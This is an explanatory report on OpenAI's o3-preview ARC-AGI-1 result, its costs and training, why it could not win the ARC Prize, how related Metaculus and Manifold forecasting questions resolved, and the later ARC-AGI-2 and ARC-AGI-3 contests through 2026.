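On 20 December 2024, six weeks after the contest closed, ARC Prize and OpenAI announced that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5% on the semi-private set. An AI system had passed 85% on unpublished ARC puzzles much earlier than most forecasters expected. But o3-preview could not have won the grand prize, and two forecasting questions that depended on this test resolved differently from each other.

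### The test

o3-preview is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested it at two levels of computing, with either 6 or 1,024 samples (separate runs of the model) for each puzzle:

| Set | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 puzzles | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 |
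| Semi-private, 100 puzzles | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 |
| Public evaluation, 400 puzzles | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | about $8,900 |
| Public evaluation, 400 puzzles | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 |

o3-preview was never on sale, so the organisers had to estimate its costs using other models' prices, and they have revised the costs twice. They now use the price of the later o3-pro, $80 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). Three of the costs in the table are theirs. They still list $66,772 for the smaller public run, but its 111 million tokens would cost $8,880 at that price. The listed figure works out to about $600 per million tokens and is probably left over from March 2025, when they used the price of a more expensive model, o1-pro.

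The choice of price matters because ARC-AGI-Pub had a $10,000 budget limit. ARC Prize ranked the 75.7% run first on that leaderboard as within budget. At $600 per million tokens, the same run would have cost about $20,000.

The extra computing roughly halved the number of failures on both sets. On the semi-private set, o3 solved about 12 more puzzles, at around $38,000 for each additional one. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

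The 87.5% score comes from only 100 puzzles, so its standard error is about three points, and o3 could easily have scored below 85% on another 100 puzzles of the same difficulty. The 91.5% score on the public evaluation set is less uncertain, but anyone can look up the answers to those puzzles.

In June, Chollet had been sceptical that a large language model would score 80% within a year. He now called o3-preview "a genuine breakthrough" and said that more computing power alone could not have got GPT-4 to the same score. He did not know how the model worked, but guessed that it searches through many possible chains of thought, each a set of instructions in ordinary language, while a second model judges which are promising.

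A computer could run Greenblatt's Python programs to check them against the demonstration pairs, but a chain of thought can't be run, so Chollet expected the judging of these chains to sometimes go wrong on unfamiliar puzzles. Even with 1,024 samples, o3-preview failed about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, including some that people find very easy. Chollet did not think it was artificial general intelligence.

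Whether the result refuted his earlier doubt depends on whether a model that searches still counts as a language model. Manifold's market on whether an LLM would win the prize had the same problem, because its terms excluded substantial search.

### Training on ARC puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 of the 400 easier puzzles, but gave no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training when it published the scores, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

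There is a good case that the training was legitimate, because the organisers published those puzzles for training, the ARChitects also trained on known puzzles, and memorized answers would not solve the hidden puzzles.

The training is a bigger problem for comparisons with other models. ARC Prize compared o3-preview's score with GPT-4o's 5% and cited the difference as evidence of a new ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks. If OpenAI had not given GPT-4o similar training, some of the difference may come from familiarity with this kind of puzzle. Only testing the same model with and without the training could separate the two explanations.

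A year later the organisers had become more worried about this. *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (ARC Prize, 2025) argued that a reasoning model can overfit even to a benchmark with hidden puzzles, if it has trained on many public puzzles that are very similar to the hidden ones. The organisers believed this was happening with ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, though they could not tell whether it was deliberate. Their evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or of colours, and in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material, but we can infer little from it about how many points that training added, or about o3-preview.

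OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the version ARC Prize had tested. The released model scored about 3% at its medium setting on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that ARC Prize had introduced the month before, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025). At the high setting, it timed out or gave no response on most puzzles. Chollet had predicted in December that o3 might score under 30% on the new puzzles even with a lot of computing. The 3% does not undermine the 87.5% from December, since both the model and the puzzles had changed, but it does show how little the earlier result carried over to the released model.

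### Would o3-preview have won the grand prize?

| Condition in 2024 | o3-preview | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% on the private set | 87.5% on the semi-private set; ARC Prize reported no run on the private set | Unknown |
| Entry through Kaggle by 10 November | Results published on 20 December, outside the contest | No |
| One P100 chip, under 12 hours | 13.8 minutes per puzzle in the larger run, or 23 hours for 100 puzzles in a row, with computing worth $456,000 | No |
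| No internet access | A commercial model run by OpenAI | No |
| Open-source release | OpenAI did not publish the model | No |

The smaller run took 1.3 minutes per puzzle, fast enough to finish within 12 hours, but it scored 75.7% and did not run on a P100. Even with a perfect score on the private set, o3 would have met only one of the five conditions.

ARC Prize confirmed in the announcement that the contest would continue and said it hoped contestants would help reproduce o3's abilities in the open. A trader could therefore think o3 made a later claim more likely, since it showed that a machine could do the puzzles, though not yet cheaply.

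### Two questions about the same result

Metaculus opened its question, *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%*, on 24 July 2024. The title included no particular set of puzzles, cost limit or requirement to publish code. The median forecast was 8 July 2026, and the middle half of the forecast ran from late June 2025 to early March 2028. The question resolved to 20 December 2024, about a year and a half before the median and six months before the start of that range.

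Only four people made forecasts, so this is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed. Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%*, a nearly identical question with 11 forecasters, had a median of 13 July 2025, a year earlier. Its lower quartile was 5 February 2025, so the o3 result came sooner than that group expected too. Metaculus showed no resolution for this second question after the o3 announcement. The two questions may have different terms despite their similar titles, so a result that settles one may not settle the other.

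Greenblatt's Manifold market asked when a system would reach 85% on the public evaluation set. Greenblatt allowed commercial models, which the prize did not, but added conditions of his own:

- The cost had to be roughly within ARC-AGI-Pub's limit of $10,000.
- A method that did much worse on the semi-private set, and so seemed heavily overfit, would not count.
- The date that mattered was the first report of the method, even if the formal submission came much later.

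Greenblatt also warned in the terms that it was unclear how to apply the cost limit to a private model with no known price, which was the situation in December. The 1,024-sample run scored 91.5% but cost 76 times the limit at the current estimate. The 6-sample run was within the limit but scored 82.8%, nine puzzles short of 85%. The market resolved No for 2024.

A Manifold trader who held Yes shares for 2024 sold them after seeing how close the cheaper run had come, and regretted trading "too fast before reading the fine print". The headline score was far above the market's threshold, so anyone who bet on it alone would have made the same mistake.

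The two runs also allow a rough estimate of the cost of reaching 85%. If the score rose by the same amount with each doubling of tokens, o3-preview would have needed about $28,000 to reach 85% on the public evaluation set, or three times the limit. Two data points can't establish that pattern, but a moderate fall in prices would probably have been enough, and traders expected one. In a copy of the market page made after the 2024 resolution, they gave success by the start of 2026 a 91% chance. A later copy shows 82%, so 2025 was apparently passing without a result that settled the market.

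### The end-of-2025 market after o3

Pfau's market on whether the prize would be claimed by the end of 2025 stood at 49% just before the o3 announcement. The announcement could not settle it, because the market required a score of 85% on the private set. It mattered more that the organisers replaced the old puzzles with ARC-AGI-2 when they opened the next contest on 26 March 2025.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format of small grids and hidden rules, but its puzzles are more complex. At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, while the average person scored 60%. A team now had to score 85% on the new private set to win the grand prize, which had risen to $700,000.

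Pfau had not specified which puzzles the 85% threshold applied to. The market's title later gained the words "v1, 2024 dataset", which tied it to the original puzzles. This preserved the original bet, but teams no longer had an official contest in which to meet its terms. By September 2025 the price had fallen to 9%, according to the list beside Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*. Two other copies of the relabelled market show 7% and 12%.

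Nobody claimed the grand prize in 2025 on either set of puzzles, so the market's terms called for No. Traders in December 2024 were betting on a second year of work on ARC-AGI-1, with the best methods from the first year published and o3 about to appear. The 2025 contest used new puzzles instead, so its outcome is only a limited test of the 49% price. A forecaster who gave 49% may have judged the technology well but failed to allow for the change of puzzles, even though the organisers had been talking about a second version since the launch.

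### The 2025 contest

Scores fell sharply on the harder puzzles. The NVARC team won the 2025 contest with 24.03%, at about 20 cents per puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, less than a third of their winning score on the old puzzles, and MindsAI came third with 12.64%. The contest drew 1,455 teams, about as many as in 2024, and gave them twice as much computing power.

The organisers also corrected two weaknesses of the first contest. Teams had to publish their code before they saw their final score, so a leading team could no longer see its result and then decide to keep its method private. Teams could also no longer use thousands of submissions to learn which changes worked on the private puzzles, because the public rankings during the contest used the semi-private set and the organisers ran the private set only once, at the end.

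Commercial systems did better on ARC-AGI-2. By the time the organisers announced the 2025 results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq had built a system that used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and repeatedly checked and revised its answers. It scored 54% at about $30 per puzzle, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Pro alone.

Traders again had to distinguish the contest from commercial models. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* covered only the winning contest entry. When OpenAI's GPT-5 came up in the comments, one trader asked what commercial models had to do with the market. Another admitted losing money after a related market rose on hopes for GPT-5. The question resolved No on 5 December 2025, although Poetiq's system had by then passed 50%, which would have meant Yes if the question had covered any AI system.

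### The grand prize in 2026

The ARC-AGI-2 contest ran again from 25 March to 2 November 2026. Entries still ran without internet access, and entrants had to open-source their code to receive a private score. Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* explicitly covered ARC-AGI-2 and any official successor. It required the organisers to announce and award at least part of the grand prize before the deadline. The price was 30% in September 2025 and 45% in a copy of the page from mid-2026.

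With eight months left, a trader there put the chance at about 12%. The best contest score was 24%, 61 points short of the target, and the best commercial model had reached only about 77%. The trader added that scores on the first benchmark had barely moved for years, and that the organisers' work on a third benchmark suggested they did not expect a winner on the second.

The gap closed within those eight months. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, 67 points above the 2025 winning score. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI grand prize.

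The four teams shared a bonus pool of $150,000, and Chen received roughly $450,000 from the prizes for scores and papers, by Faisal's account. All the winning programs are open source and run offline. Under its terms, the Manifold market resolves Yes if any part of the grand prize is awarded, so the low estimate from the spring was badly wrong.

Teams therefore satisfied the kind of conditions that had excluded o3-preview while working on harder puzzles, nearly two and a half years after the first contest opened.

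The organisers have moved most of their attention to ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with interactive environments whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Its $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed, and the best contest entry scored 72.56%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3% on the standard setup that ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models. A question about whether an AI system will reach 85% on ARC-AGI-3 would need to specify the setup, because GPT-6.2 Astra exceeded 85% with one and fell short with the other.
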